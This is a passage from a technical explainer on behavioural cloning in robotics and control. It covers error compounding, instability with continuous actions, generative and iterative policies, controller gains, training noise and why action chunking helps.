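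The formula is also a poor guide to how many demonstrations to collect. A network with a million adjustable 32-bit numbers has 2^(32,000,000) possible settings. If each one counts as a candidate policy, log|Π| is about 22 million, and the limit is useless with fewer demonstrations than that. Foster and colleagues leave finding a better measure of complexity as an open problem. Their result is more useful for showing how the amount of data needed changes with the length of the task.

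### Longer tasks in practice

Foster and colleagues tested this by training clones on tasks of different lengths, scaling the scores so that the expert averaged about 1 at every length. For a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game Beamrider, the lengths ranged from 50 to 500 steps. With the same number of demonstrations, the walker's clones did about equally well at all lengths, and the Beamrider clones did slightly better on longer runs. Longer demonstrations contain more recorded pairs, which may explain the improvement.

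In two other tasks, performance fell as runs got longer, slightly when a simulated car had to dodge more obstacles and more clearly when a small language model had to close a longer series of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's rule becoming more complex. As evidence, they show that the weights of the expert networks grew with task length, especially for brackets. Weight size is only a rough measure of complexity, but the explanation is reasonable because closing more brackets requires keeping track of more of them.

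The conditions in these tests favoured cloning. Each clone had the same type of network as its expert, so it could represent the expert's policy, and the walker and game experts always took their preferred action. The walker result is still notable because the walker's actions are continuous, so the guarantee for discrete actions doesn't cover it.

With the walker, a clone's error on held-out demonstrations sometimes predicted how well it would perform. During one training run with log-loss, lower held-out error correlated closely with higher reward. When the researchers trained with squared error instead, some versions of the clone had nearly the same held-out error but earned very different rewards.

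### Gaps that no offline method can fill

Rajaraman and colleagues show that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable. For any method that learns from n demonstrations, they prove, there is a task with |S| possible situations in which the expected loss is at least of order

|S|T²/n

Behavioural cloning achieves this order when the expert always acts the same way, so no other method can do much better in the worst case, even if the learner can consult the expert during n practice runs. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that consulting the expert has an advantage when the expert's effort is measured per labelled situation instead of per run and mistakes are easy to recover from.

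*Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) describes the kind of task behind this limit. In each ordinary situation, one action earns a reward and leads to another ordinary situation chosen at random. Every other action traps the learner in a situation with no reward. A learner that hasn't seen what the expert does in a situation has no basis for choosing an action there.

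Suppose that ten rare situations each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising at any step, and that the learner has 1,000 demonstrations. Each rare situation has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never appearing at a given step in any demonstration. The learner therefore has about a 0.37% chance at each step of meeting a situation it hasn't seen at that step. If it guesses between two actions when this happens, it reaches the dead end about half the time. On average, it loses about 9 steps of a 100-step task and about 33 steps of a 200-step task.

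Rajaraman and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues', because it allows the right action in the same situation to change from step to step, so what the expert did at step 3 may be wrong at step 40. If one rule covers every step, the learner can combine data from all the steps. Each rare situation then appears about 100 times in 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps, and the gap almost certainly disappears.

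A learner that knows exactly how each action changes the situation can also reduce the loss. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation, Rajaraman and colleagues give a method whose loss grows at most as T^1.5 for a given number of demonstrations. The method copies the expert wherever the recordings show what to do. Elsewhere, it chooses actions so that it visits each situation about as often as the expert does.

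### Actions that no demonstration determines

In an unfamiliar situation, the learner in this example picks an action at random, but a neural network computes one from whatever features it detects. Its action therefore depends on which recorded situations have similar features. Suppose a car drifts off the road and the camera image there resembles a left-hand bend. The clone steers left, as the drivers did in the bend. This brings the car back if it drifted off to the right, but takes it further off the road if it drifted to the left.

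The training loss doesn't measure what a driving network does at the edge of the road if the recordings contain no views from there, so two networks can fit the recordings equally well and still act differently in that position. This may be why Codevilla and colleagues' imitation-trained driving networks failed in different ways when only the random seed differed. A network that always picks its most likely action will also repeat that action each time it meets the same unfamiliar view, which can look like a habit even though no recorded driver had it.

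Compounding error therefore helps explain how a clone gets into situations where it does something new, but not which new thing it does. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, any action the expert wouldn't have taken counts as a disagreement, so the whole-run measure ρ is the largest fraction of runs in which such actions can appear. This limit doesn't apply to habits the clone copies from the expert. A clone that holds the wheel too far left because the expert did is agreeing with the expert, so it can do this in every run even when ρ is zero.

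## Why are continuous actions harder to imitate than discrete ones?

A clone that chooses between left, right and straight on can match the expert's action exactly, but one that outputs a steering angle almost never does. If the driver turned the wheel 12.4037 degrees and the clone outputs 12.4036, the two actions differ, although the car behaves the same.

The guarantees for discrete actions depend on the clone matching the expert's actions exactly. Foster and colleagues bound the clone's loss by Rρ, where R is the largest possible loss and ρ is the chance that the clone and the expert disagree at least once in a run. With real-valued actions they disagree in practically every run, so ρ is practically 1 and the bound rules out almost nothing. The log-loss guarantee also fails, because a deterministic expert and a deterministic clone whose actions never exactly match never produce the same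 run.

More data doesn't solve this. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a learner that reproduces an unknown function of one number, whose slope never exceeds 1, from n exact samples. The learner can reduce its typical error to about 1/n, but in the worst case its chance of being exactly right at a new point is zero for every n.

Even if you count two actions as the same when they are close enough, the small remaining differences can grow during a rollout.

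### A tiny error that multiplies

Suppose x is a cart's distance from the middle of its track and u is the action, and that

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t)

With no action, the cart loses a tenth of its displacement x at each step. The expert takes the action u = −0.5x, which leaves 0.4 of the displacement after each step. A clone takes the action u = +0.2x, so each step multiplies the displacement by 1.1.

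If the cart stays within 0.001 of the middle in the demonstrations, the clone's action differs from the expert's by at most 0.0007. Yet in a rollout that starts at 0.001, the displacement passes 1 after 73 steps and reaches about 14 after 100. With no action, the displacement would have shrunk to almost nothing.

For discrete actions, the worst-case loss grows with the square of the task's length, but the cart's displacement grows exponentially, reaching about 190,000 after a 200-step rollout. In practice, the cart would hit the end of its track long before that.

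The clone's error is small in absolute terms but not relative to the expert's actions, which are never larger than 0.0005. A learner with exact recordings of this cart could also work out the coefficient −0.5 from a single pair. In real data, such small actions may be mixed with much larger ones, and squared error then gives them almost no weight. But showing that the problem can defeat any learning method requires recordings from which the right coefficient can't be determined.

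### Two systems with identical recordings

Simchowitz and colleagues construct such recordings from systems that are very forgiving. They require exponential stability, which means that the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially. Take two runs of the same system, with situations x and x′ and actions u and u′. The system is exponentially stable if

‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ Bλᵗ‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + Σₖ Bλᵗ⁻ᵏ‖u(k) − u′(k)‖

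where B and λ are constants, λ is below 1, and the sum covers steps 1 to t. The cart satisfies this with B = 1 and λ = 0.9, so a push loses 90% of its effect within 22 steps. It is also stable with the expert in control, with λ = 0.4. The trouble is that it isn't stable with the clone in control.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if a clone keeps the system stable, its execution error is at most B(2 + L)/(1 − λ) times its training error, where L is the steepest rate at which the clone's action changes with the situation. The bound holds for any cost that changes no faster than the situation and the action do. A clone that played −0.4x on the cart would have λ = 0.5 and L = 0.4, so its execution error would be at most 4.8 times its training error for a task of any length.

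A learner that knew how the system responds to actions could limit itself to policies that keep the system stable. With only recordings, the learner may be unable to tell which policies those are. The table shows one version of the pair of systems used in the proof. Each system has two quantities, p and q, with a separate action for each quantity.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next p | 1.2p + 0.3q + uₚ | −0.95p + 0.3q + uₚ |
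| Next q | −0.3p + 0.6q + u_q | 0.6q + u_q |
| Expert's uₚ | −1.2p − 0.3q | 0.95p − 0.3q |
| Expert's u_q | 0.3p | 0 |

Both systems are stable without any action, and each is stable under its own expert. If every recording starts with p at zero, the expert keeps it there, q shrinks to 0.6 times its previous value at each step, and the recorded actions are uₚ = −0.3q and u_q = 0. These recordings are the same in both systems, so the learner can't use them to identify which system it faces.

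A clone that copies the recorded actions outputs uₚ = ap − 0.3q, where the recordings don't determine the coefficient a. Each step then multiplies p by 1.2 + a in System 1 and by a − 0.95 in System 2. To make p shrink, a has to be between −2.2 and −0.2 in System 1, and between −0.05 and 1.95 in System 2. No value of a satisfies both conditions, and even the best compromise, a = −0.125, makes the magnitude of p grow by 7.5% per step in either system.

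System 1 is stable without any action because the interaction between p and q keeps both from growing. The expert's −0.3q term cancels the influence of q on p, which removes this stabilising effect, and the expert replaces it with a separate correction. The clone copies the cancellation, but the demonstrations it was trained on never show the correction.

The proof also needs something to push p away from zero. So half of the runs start in a separate region, where the expert's action follows a curve and brings the system exactly to zero in one step. No finite number of recordings determines the curve exactly, so the clone misses zero slightly and p starts to grow.

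Let ε be the training error that a good learner can reach with the available demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for any learning method that returns what they call simple policies, there is a system in this family where the execution error is at least a constant times

min(1.05ᴴε, 1/(ML²))

Here L limits how steeply the clone's action can change, and M limits how quickly that steepness can change. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The second term accounts for learners that avoid this growth by not copying the expert's response to q, which causes an error of at least about that size.

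### Which policies can escape

A simple policy here is memoryless and smooth, and is either deterministic or random in the same way in every state, for example by adding the same amount of noise to every action. The result applies to behavioural cloning and every other method that learns such a policy with no data other than the demonstrations, even if it is also given the function that scores each step.

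Simchowitz and colleagues use a smaller example to show how other policies can escape. Suppose that x(t+1) is either 1.1x(t) + u(t) or −1.1x(t) + u(t), and the learner doesn't know which. Near zero, a smooth deterministic policy without memory behaves like u = kx, and for any k, at least one of the two systems grows by 10% or more per step. Several less conventional policies do better:

- Playing −1.1x and +1.1x on alternate steps brings x to zero within two steps, because one of the two actions cancels the system's response. A wrong guess multiplies x by 2.2, but this happens only once.
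- A policy with memory can work out the sign from the first step and then cancel x exactly.
- Choosing between −1.1x and +1.1x at random halves the chance at each step that x is still away from zero. In the rare runs of bad luck, x becomes very large, so this works only if the cost of a step has an upper limit.
- A deterministic policy can switch between −1.1x and +1.1x depending on the size of x. One or two wrong guesses then carry x into a range where the policy makes the opposite choice. This policy changes abruptly near zero, so it isn't smooth.

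Randomness that depends on the situation reduces the damage but does not eliminate it. Simchowitz and colleagues studied a wide class of random policies whose average action is still smooth, using a measure of execution error that gives more weight to rare disasters. They prove that this error either grows exponentially or falls more slowly than the training error as demonstrations are added.

If the system is unstable when nobody acts, and enough quantities describe the situation (about 43 for a task of 100 steps), none of these tricks works in general. The error can double at every step until it reaches a fixed level, whatever policy the learner picks and however it uses the demonstrations. At that rate, an error of one millionth would grow to 1 in about 20 steps.

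More varied demonstrations remove the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the recorded situations are spread smoothly over a region instead of lying on a thin line, the execution error of plain behavioural cloning grows only in proportion to H. The result requires the expert to keep the system stable, even if the system would be unstable without the expert. The spread helps because a smooth clone can't be badly wrong at one point while being right everywhere around it, so its mistakes show up in the training error. For example, if the demonstrations of the cart had ranged from −1 to 1, the clone's error would have reached 0.7. Adding noise during data collection is one way to get this spread.

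### When doing nothing works better

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system of this kind, using 8,192 demonstrations and rollouts of up to 32 steps. They measured how far each policy strayed along the direction where the expert stays at zero. A clone trained on squared error strayed further and further. Its rollouts got worse during training even as its validation loss, the error on held-out demonstrations, fell.

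Diffusion Policy strayed less, and did even better when it carried out four or eight actions at a time. But random actions, or none at all, did worse than the learned policies at first and eventually better than all of them, because the system kept absorbing the disturbances and the errors didn't build up.

The result shows that the clone's own reactions caused the instability. It doesn't show that inaction is a good policy. Inaction scores well here because the score depends on staying near zero, which this system does without help. A robot that has to put a plug in a socket can't do it by keeping still.

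The theorem describes the worst system in a deliberately difficult family, so it doesn't predict what happens in an ordinary task. Foster and colleagues' simulated walkers also had continuous actions, but their clones did about as well over 500 steps as over 50. The walkers may have visited a wider range of situations than the systems in the proof, although nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

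### Steering between left and right

Continuous actions also allow a clone to output something halfway between two things the expert did. Suppose that drivers meet an obstacle in the middle of the road. Half of them steer 20 degrees to the left and half steer 20 degrees to the right. If the clone steers u degrees, with left as negative, its average squared error is

½(u + 20)² + ½(u − 20)² = u² + 400

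Suppose half of drivers steer 20 degrees left to avoid an obstacle and half steer 20 degrees right. A clone trained to minimise mean squared error drives straight into the obstacle, because going straight has an error of 400, while steering 20 degrees to either side has an error of 800. If 60% of drivers go left, the clone steers 4 degrees left and probably still hits the obstacle.

Training on absolute error would make the clone go left with the 60% majority, but if the demonstrations were evenly split, every angle between the two choices would have the same loss. A clone with discrete actions doesn't have this problem, because it can pick either "left" or "right".

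Generative policies bring this ability to continuous actions by learning a distribution of actions for each observation and sampling from it. Diffusion Policy is one example, and flow policies are closely related. Training a flow policy involves mixing the expert's action a with random noise z to get ta + (1 − t)z, for t between 0 and 1, and teaching the network to predict the direction from the noise to the action, a − z. To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in a few steps. Depending on the noise, the resulting action can go left or right of the obstacle.

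### Do generative policies work because they can choose?

Generative policies have often done better than policies trained on squared error, and many researchers credited this to generative policies' ability to represent several options. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Much Ado About Noising*, using 28 common benchmarks, most of them simulated robot tasks. They gave both kinds of policy the same network, which earlier comparisons had often not done. The squared-error policies came within 5% of the generative (flow) policies on all but a handful of tasks. Those exceptions were tasks that needed high precision, such as inserting a part, and not the tasks that most obviously offered a choice of routes.

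Pan and colleagues then checked whether the flow policies had learned separate options. They sampled many actions in situations where the options should have been clearest, such as when a robot has to push a T-shaped block and can go around it either way. The actions formed a single cluster each time. The researchers also replaced the policy's random choice with the average of 64 samples, and success rates hardly changed. If the samples had been a mixture of left and right, averaging them would have caused the kind of failure in the obstacle example.

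| Task | Noise set to zero | Random noise | Average of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen tasks | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Hanging a tool | 78% | 80% | 76% |

Pan and colleagues suggest that the recordings rarely show different actions for the same observation. An observation may consist of dozens of numbers or a whole image, and a few hundred demonstrations cover so few of the possibilities that almost no two observations are alike. A driver who went left was probably slightly to the left already, so the clone can learn to go left from that position and right from one slightly further right. A policy whose output changes continuously must still steer straight somewhere in between, but the range of positions where it does so can be very narrow.

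In the kitchen simulation, where people had done the tasks in different orders, policies trained on squared error varied the order about as much as flow policies did. Slight differences in starting position were enough to lead to different choices.

Another of their tests is less conclusive. They collected new demonstrations of the tool-hanging task from a trained flow policy with its noise switched off, so that the expert always acted the same way in the same situation. A flow policy trained on these demonstrations still outperformed a squared-error policy, by 72% to 64%. That gap of 8 percentage points was down from 20 with the original human demonstrations (78% to 58%). The human demonstrators may have chosen among several options or varied randomly in other ways, which could account for much of the change. But the new demonstrations also came from a different expert, so it's unclear how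 much.

### Two predictions instead of one

To find out what does help, Pan and colleagues built a policy that keeps only some parts of a flow policy. Their minimal iterative policy predicts an action from the observation, then feeds that prediction back into the network and predicts again. Its training loss is

L = ‖π(o, 0, 0) − a‖² + ‖π(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a‖²

where o is the observation, a the expert's action and z random noise. The last input tells the network which of the two predictions to make. When the policy acts, it uses no noise, and 0.9 times its own first prediction takes the place of the noisy expert action.

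This policy doesn't learn a distribution over actions and always gives the same action for the same observation, yet it did about as well as flow policies across the benchmarks. With a large pretrained model, it succeeded 82.2% of the time on the hardest of four groups of tasks, compared with 81.6% for the flow policy and 78.0% for the policy trained with squared error.

Both the noise and the repeated prediction were necessary. A version with noise but only one prediction did no better than squared error, and a version with two predictions but no noise did worse. Pan and colleagues explain this as a small imitation problem inside the network. Without noise, the second prediction during training always starts from a scaled copy of the correct answer. When the policy acts, the second prediction starts from the flawed first one, which the network has never learned to correct.

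Pan and colleagues found that policies with very different success rates had the same validation loss. In slightly disturbed situations, the more successful policies' actions stayed closer to combinations of the expert's actions in similar situations. Pan and colleagues don't know why repeated prediction has this effect, or whether this effect causes the higher success rates.

They also found that squared-error policies reacted more strongly to small disturbances. In the block-pushing task, the action changed about twice as much for the same change in the situation. This may matter because a strong reaction in the wrong direction made the cart run away.

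Simchowitz and colleagues had also seen a generative policy do better with an expert who had only one way of acting. One possible reason, according to their theory, is that the policy's randomness depends on the situation. That can't explain the success of Pan and colleagues' policy, which isn't random when it acts. Mode averaging could still be harmful where real conflicts exist, and a small example from Pan and colleagues reproduces it. They leave open how often such conflicts arise when one policy learns many different tasks.

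### The controller between the policy and the motors

In many robots, the policy doesn't control the motors directly. It outputs a target position, and a PD (proportional-derivative) controller turns this into a force on the joint:

τ = Kₚ(a − q) − K_d q̇ + g(q)

Here a is the target, q is the joint's position, q̇ is its speed and g(q) is a correction that depends on position. Kₚ is the stiffness, which pulls the joint towards the target like a spring, and K_d is the damping, which resists movement. The robot's builders choose both numbers, which are called gains.

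Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, calculates how these gains change the effect of a clone's errors. For a single joint with independent random errors of strength σ² in its targets, the variance of the position error settles at

σ²Kₚ / (2K_d)

Doubling the stiffness doubles the variance of the position error, and doubling the damping halves it. Suppose that a peg has 3 millimetres of clearance and the position error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. The peg is then outside its clearance 0.3% of the time. Doubling the stiffness raises this to 3.4%, even though the clone's predictions stay the same.

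A stiff controller moves the robot quickly to whatever position the clone commands, including a wrong one. A soft, heavily damped controller smooths out brief errors but also makes the expert's commands harder to predict, so the clone's validation loss can go up.

Seo combines these effects in an upper bound on the chance that a robot with n joints strays further than r from the expert's path within H steps:

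2n(H + 1) exp(−r² / (2nΓ(V + s)))

V is the validation loss, s accounts for any larger errors the clone makes in rollouts, and Γ measures how much the controller amplifies errors. The bound depends on amplification times error. If s is negligible, this product is 0.1 for a soft controller with a loss of 0.02 and an amplification of 5, and 0.2 for a stiff controller with a loss of 0.01 and an amplification of 20. The stiff controller has the worse bound even though its loss is half as large. Seo cites experiments by Bronars and colleagues in which soft, heavily damped controllers succeeded more often despite a higher validation loss.

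The calculation assumes that each error is independent of earlier ones, so it does not account for the cart, where a displacement caused the next wrong action. Seo's result explains how the robot's hardware settings amplify a clone's mistakes, but not how those mistakes lead to others.

### Rollouts that change from one training step to the next

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time. Each adjustment is slightly off because the batch isn't fully representative. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) found that these small random errors can determine whether a clone walks or falls.

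One experiment was designed to make imitation as easy as possible. The expert was a program that controlled a simulated two-legged walker and always acted the same way in the same situation. The policy trained to imitate it had 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each and could represent the expert's policy. Its validation loss fell smoothly, but the reward it earned in rollouts swung wildly, even between consecutive updates.

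The same happened when they trained on fresh demonstrations at every step, so a lack of data wasn't the cause. They then took a clone that walked well and moved its weights slightly in random directions that training might have taken. The validation loss hardly changed, but the reward rose and fell sharply.

This can happen with the cart. If the clone plays u = 0.09x, each step multiplies the displacement by 0.99, and almost nothing is left after 1,000 steps. If an update changes the coefficient to 0.11, each step multiplies the displacement by 1.01, and after 1,000 steps the displacement is about 21,000 times larger. In demonstrations within 0.001 of the middle, this update changes the clone's actions by at most 0.00002.

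Changing the network or using standard methods to prevent overfitting did not stop the swings. Smaller updates and larger batches did, but they made training much slower. The most practical remedy was to keep a running average of the weights during training and use it as the policy. This removed most of the swings with almost no extra computation.

Block and colleagues gave their clones the previous action as an input, as many researchers do. A clone that relies on its last action may be especially sensitive to small changes, so performance might swing less without that input. Their results still show that it is risky to judge a training method by one saved version of a policy, because a version saved slightly later might have performed very differently.

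### Why validation loss can pick the wrong policy

Validation loss, like training error, covers only situations the expert visited. Zhang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)*, work out exactly what this hides in linear systems. If the quantities that describe the situation don't affect one another, and the clone multiplies quantity i by kᵢ where the expert multiplies it by kᵢ*, their formulas reduce to

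validation loss = Σᵢ (kᵢ − kᵢ*)² × (average squared size of quantity i in the expert's runs)

rollout error = Σᵢ (kᵢ − kᵢ*)² × (average squared size of quantity i in the clone's runs)

Suppose a vehicle's sideways offset and its deviation from a target speed each behave like the cart, with small random disturbances at every step. The expert again uses a coefficient of −0.5 for both. In the expert's runs, the average squared speed deviation is 1 and the average squared offset is 0.0001. One clone matches the expert's coefficient for speed but uses +0.2 for the offset, while another matches it for the offset but uses −0.4 for speed.

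| Clone | Validation loss | Average rollout error over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the offset | 0.00005 | about 2,100 |
| Wrong about speed | 0.01 | 0.011 |

Anyone who chose by validation loss would pick the clone that runs off the road, because its loss is 200 times lower. The expert keeps the offset so small that the error barely shows up in the recordings.

This also affects how the clone learns. Gradient descent corrects a coefficient at a rate proportional to the average squared size of the quantity it multiplies, so here it corrects the offset 10,000 times more slowly than the speed. DoPr, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, compensates for this in every layer of the network. It multiplies the layer's gradient G by the inverse of Σ_z, a matrix that records how much the layer's inputs vary and how they vary together:

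M = G Σ_z⁻¹

An ordinary optimiser such as Adam then updates the weights with M instead of G. In the vehicle example, this would correct both coefficients at the same rate.

Zhang and colleagues added this step to four optimisers and trained clones of a simulated humanoid. The final reward rose in every case, although the validation loss did not consistently improve. On two difficult robot tasks, hanging a tool and passing an object between two arms, clones trained with DoPr succeeded more often than those trained with the ordinary optimisers, even though their training loss was the same or worse. These comparisons used three random seeds per method and the best version saved during each run, so they reflect the method's potential more than the result a user should expect from a single run.

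Like Block and colleagues' averaging, DoPr makes better use of what the recordings contain. It speeds up learning about quantities that vary a little but can't help with one that never varies. In the pair of systems with identical recordings, p is always zero where the expert's correction matters, so no optimiser could learn which way to push it.

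## Why does carrying out several predicted actions at once help?

Two robot-learning methods, ACT and Diffusion Policy, popularised action chunks in 2023. An action chunk is a sequence of actions that a clone predicts from one observation and carries out open loop, meaning without using new observations. For example, a clone might predict 20 actions, carry out the first 10, discard the rest and predict 20 more from a new image. Most large robot policies now use action chunks, and some act for up to a second between observations.

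The success of chunks is puzzling because a chunk ignores new information. If a cup slips just after the clone's latest observation, the clone still carries out the rest of the chunk. Robots that plan with a model of their own movements usually do best when they replan as often as possible, but clones tend to do better when they observe less often, up to a point. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained clones to hang a tool on a frame in simulation. The clones succeeded in 28% of attempts when they chose one action at a time, and in 75% with chunks.

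Chunks of actions help partly because a network takes time to compute an action, and a real robot can sag or drift while it waits. Chunks also help in simulators that pause while the network computes, and researchers disagree about why. Some think chunks stop a clone's own reactions from amplifying its errors. Others think chunks make up for the clone's lack of memory when it imitates people, whose actions depend on more than what they currently observe.

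### Fewer chances to react badly

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) take the first view in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. The runaway cart illustrates this view. Left alone, the cart loses a tenth of its displacement x at each step, but the clone's push of +0.2x more than cancels this loss.

Suppose the same clone plans several pushes at once, based on a prediction that the displacement will halve at each step. It then pushes with 0.2x, 0.1x, 0.05x and so on before observing the cart again. Every push is still in the wrong direction, but the pushes get smaller while the cart keeps losing a tenth of its displacement at each step. After four steps the displacement is 0.95x, and after ten it is 0.52x. Over 100 steps, a displacement of 0.001 shrinks to less than 0.000002 if the clone observes the cart every ten steps,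 but grows to about 14 if it observes the cart at every step.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that:

- the system is exponentially stable when nobody acts;
- neither the expert's actions nor the clone's change too steeply with the situation;
- each chunk is a plan that would keep the system stable if the system behaved as the plan assumes;
- the clone carries out enough actions before it looks again.

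The execution error is then at most a constant times the training error, however long the task is. The plan's assumption about the system doesn't have to be accurate, as the cart shows. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of a number that measures how strongly the system and the policies react to changes. If disturbances shrink by a tenth per step, doubling that number adds about seven steps to the chunk. Chunks longer than required help little more.

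The exponential lower bound for stable systems doesn't apply to chunking because it covers only memoryless policies, and a clone partway through a chunk is acting on an earlier observation. A clone that predicts several actions but carries out only the first before observing again is still memoryless, so the bound applies to it.

Many robot arms roughly satisfy the stability condition, because a controller moves the arm to the positions the clone commands. A wrong command therefore has little effect once correct ones follow.

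Zhang and colleagues tested their explanation on the tool-hanging task. Their expert was a trained network that received the complete state of the simulation and always acted the same way in the same situation. They trained clones on 100 of its runs. The number of actions the clones predicted made some difference, but carrying out slightly more of those actions before the next observation raised success drastically. Because the demonstrations came from a network, human pauses and habits can't explain the gain.

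They also tried chunks on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without a controller of this kind. Performance collapsed, as expected from the theory.

### Demonstrations with added noise

For systems that are unstable when nobody acts, Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations instead. Software adds random noise to each of the expert's actions before the robot carries it out, but the recording keeps the intended action. If a driver holds the wheel straight and the noise turns it by 5 degrees, the recorded action is still "straight", and the next few frames show the driver steering back.

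They prove that if half the runs are noisy and half are clean, the execution error of an ordinary memoryless clone is at most a constant times H times its training error. The proof assumes that the expert keeps the system stable and that the system and policies are smooth. The noise helps because it enters through the actions, as the clone's errors do. It therefore pushes the system furthest in the directions where those errors would grow fastest, so the data contains the most corrections in those directions.

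The clean runs matter because noise can shift the system's average path. A clone trained only on noisy runs could then be slightly wrong on the path it is meant to follow.

On HalfCheetah, noise improved the clones when the recordings kept the intended actions. Training on the noisy actions instead was catastrophic at a noise level of about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. A single round of noisy recording did about as well as DAgger and DART, which collect new data over several rounds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random noise may be unsuitable for robots doing very dexterous work.

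### Actions that match an older view

Lazzati and colleagues looked for the explanation in Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated robot tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They trained clones to predict 20 actions from each image, then measured how well the clones predicted a person's action from newer and older images.

An image ten steps old, or about half a second at the recordings' 20 steps per second, gave the best predictions of people's actions. Any image up to 17 steps old gave a better prediction than the current one. This suggests that people react with a delay, because an older image couldn't contain more information about their action if they reacted only to what was in front of them. Experimenters who trained programs to imitate pilots in the 1990s had guessed at such a delay when they matched each action with an earlier state of the flight simulator.

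An old image can help a policy time its actions. In one task, the person moves the robot's gripper to a drawer handle, stops for several steps and then pulls. During the pause, the current image doesn't show how long the gripper has been still. An image from before the pause shows the gripper on its way to the handle, and the gripper's position in that image indicates how soon the pull is due.

If chunks help only because they rely on old observations, a delayed policy should do as well as a chunking one. A delayed policy chooses a new action at every step, like an ordinary clone, but bases it on an observation from k steps earlier. On Libero-90, clones that used the current image succeeded in 68.9% of attempts, chunking clones in 89.2% and delayed clones in 94.0%. The improvement on these tasks therefore did not require carrying out a planned sequence.

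Human timing explains only part of the gain, though. Across the 90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much an older image improved the prediction and how much chunks improved success. In several tasks, the current image predicted the person's actions about as well as any other, and chunks still helped considerably.

They attribute some of the rest to slower error growth. Suppose that when the clone's situation differs from the expert's by d, its action can differ by up to d. The two differences can add up, so one step can turn d into 2d, and H steps can multiply an error by 2ᴴ.

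A clone that carries out k actions from one observation bases them all on the same initial difference. Each action adds at most d, so by the end of the chunk the difference is at most d + kd, or (k + 1)d. A task of H steps contains H/k chunks, which gives a factor of

(k + 1)^(H/k)

With H = 100 and k = 10, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) for the memoryless clone and 11¹⁰ (about 2.6 × 10¹⁰) for the chunking clone.

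Lazzati and colleagues prove that a memoryless clone's loss can reach the order of 2ᴴε, where ε is its training error, and that a chunking clone's loss is at most of order (k + 1)^(H/k)ε. The same upper limit holds for a delayed clone, because each of its actions relies on an observation from before the latest errors built up. Since a delayed clone makes as many decisions as a memoryless one, this shared limit is evidence against the usual explanation that chunks help by reducing the number of decisions.

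The cart example is consistent with this. With a delay of two steps, the cart's clone would carry out the third push of an old plan, which is 0.05 times the displacement two steps earlier. That push is too weak to outweigh the tenth of its displacement that the cart loses at each step, so the displacement shrinks.

These factors are too loose to predict what a robot will do. If ε is one millionth, even the smaller one allows a loss of 26,000, while a 100-step task can lose at most 100 at one point per step. When the clone's actions are positions for the robot to move to, similar reasoning gives factors of about H² for a memoryless clone and H²/k for the other two, or 10,000 and 1,000 here. The comparison also assumes that the clone predicts the last action of a chunk as accurately as the first, but predicting the last action accurately gets harder as chunks get longer.

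Lazzati and colleagues also tested the explanation that predicting many actions teaches the network to extract better information from images. Training on chunks helped clones that then acted on the current image alone, but it made no meaningful difference to delayed clones.

### One policy or twenty?

A fixed delay was not always enough. The table shows each method's success rate, at its best chunk length or delay, on Libero-90 and four tasks from another set, Robomimic.

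| Task | Current image only | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay | Average over delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 92.7% |
| Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% | 80.6% |
| Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% | 12.2% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% | 42.2% |

Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call implicit ensembling. An ensemble is a group of predictors whose combined output is usually better than a typical member's. A network that predicts 20 actions from each image learns to predict actions at 20 different delays after the image, so it resembles 20 delayed policies in one. Executing a chunk uses several of these policies in turn, whereas acting with a fixed delay uses only one.

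To test this, they had the clone pick a delay at random at every step, which uses all the predictors without carrying out a chunk. This nearly matched chunking, though it was 3.4 percentage points behind on Tool Hang. They repeated the comparison with a real robot arm that put a carrot in a bowl, took bread out of a toaster and put a piece of sushi in a cup, with 50 attempts per policy on each task. A fixed delay did better than using only the current image but generally worse than chunking, while random delays did as well as chunking or better.

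The last column of the table fits this explanation poorly. Ensembles usually work by averaging, and averaging over delays predicted the human's actions better than chunks did. Yet on Tool Hang, the averaged clone did worse than one with a single fixed delay. Random delays do well even though each action comes from only one of the predictors. The experiments therefore show that varying the delay helps, but they don't show that it helps for the reason ensembles usually do.

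Lazzati and colleagues also trained several separate networks and combined them, which raised success from 12.6% to 41.5% on Transport and from 75.2% to 87.6% on Tool Hang. Combining networks might also have improved a policy without chunks or delays, so these gains are weak evidence about why chunks work.

Delays also could not replace chunks when the robot took 50 to 60 actions per second. Treating every five actions as one restored much of the performance. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that people adjust their movements only two to ten times per second, so at high recording rates neighbouring actions are part of the same decision.

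### Changing the expert instead of the clone

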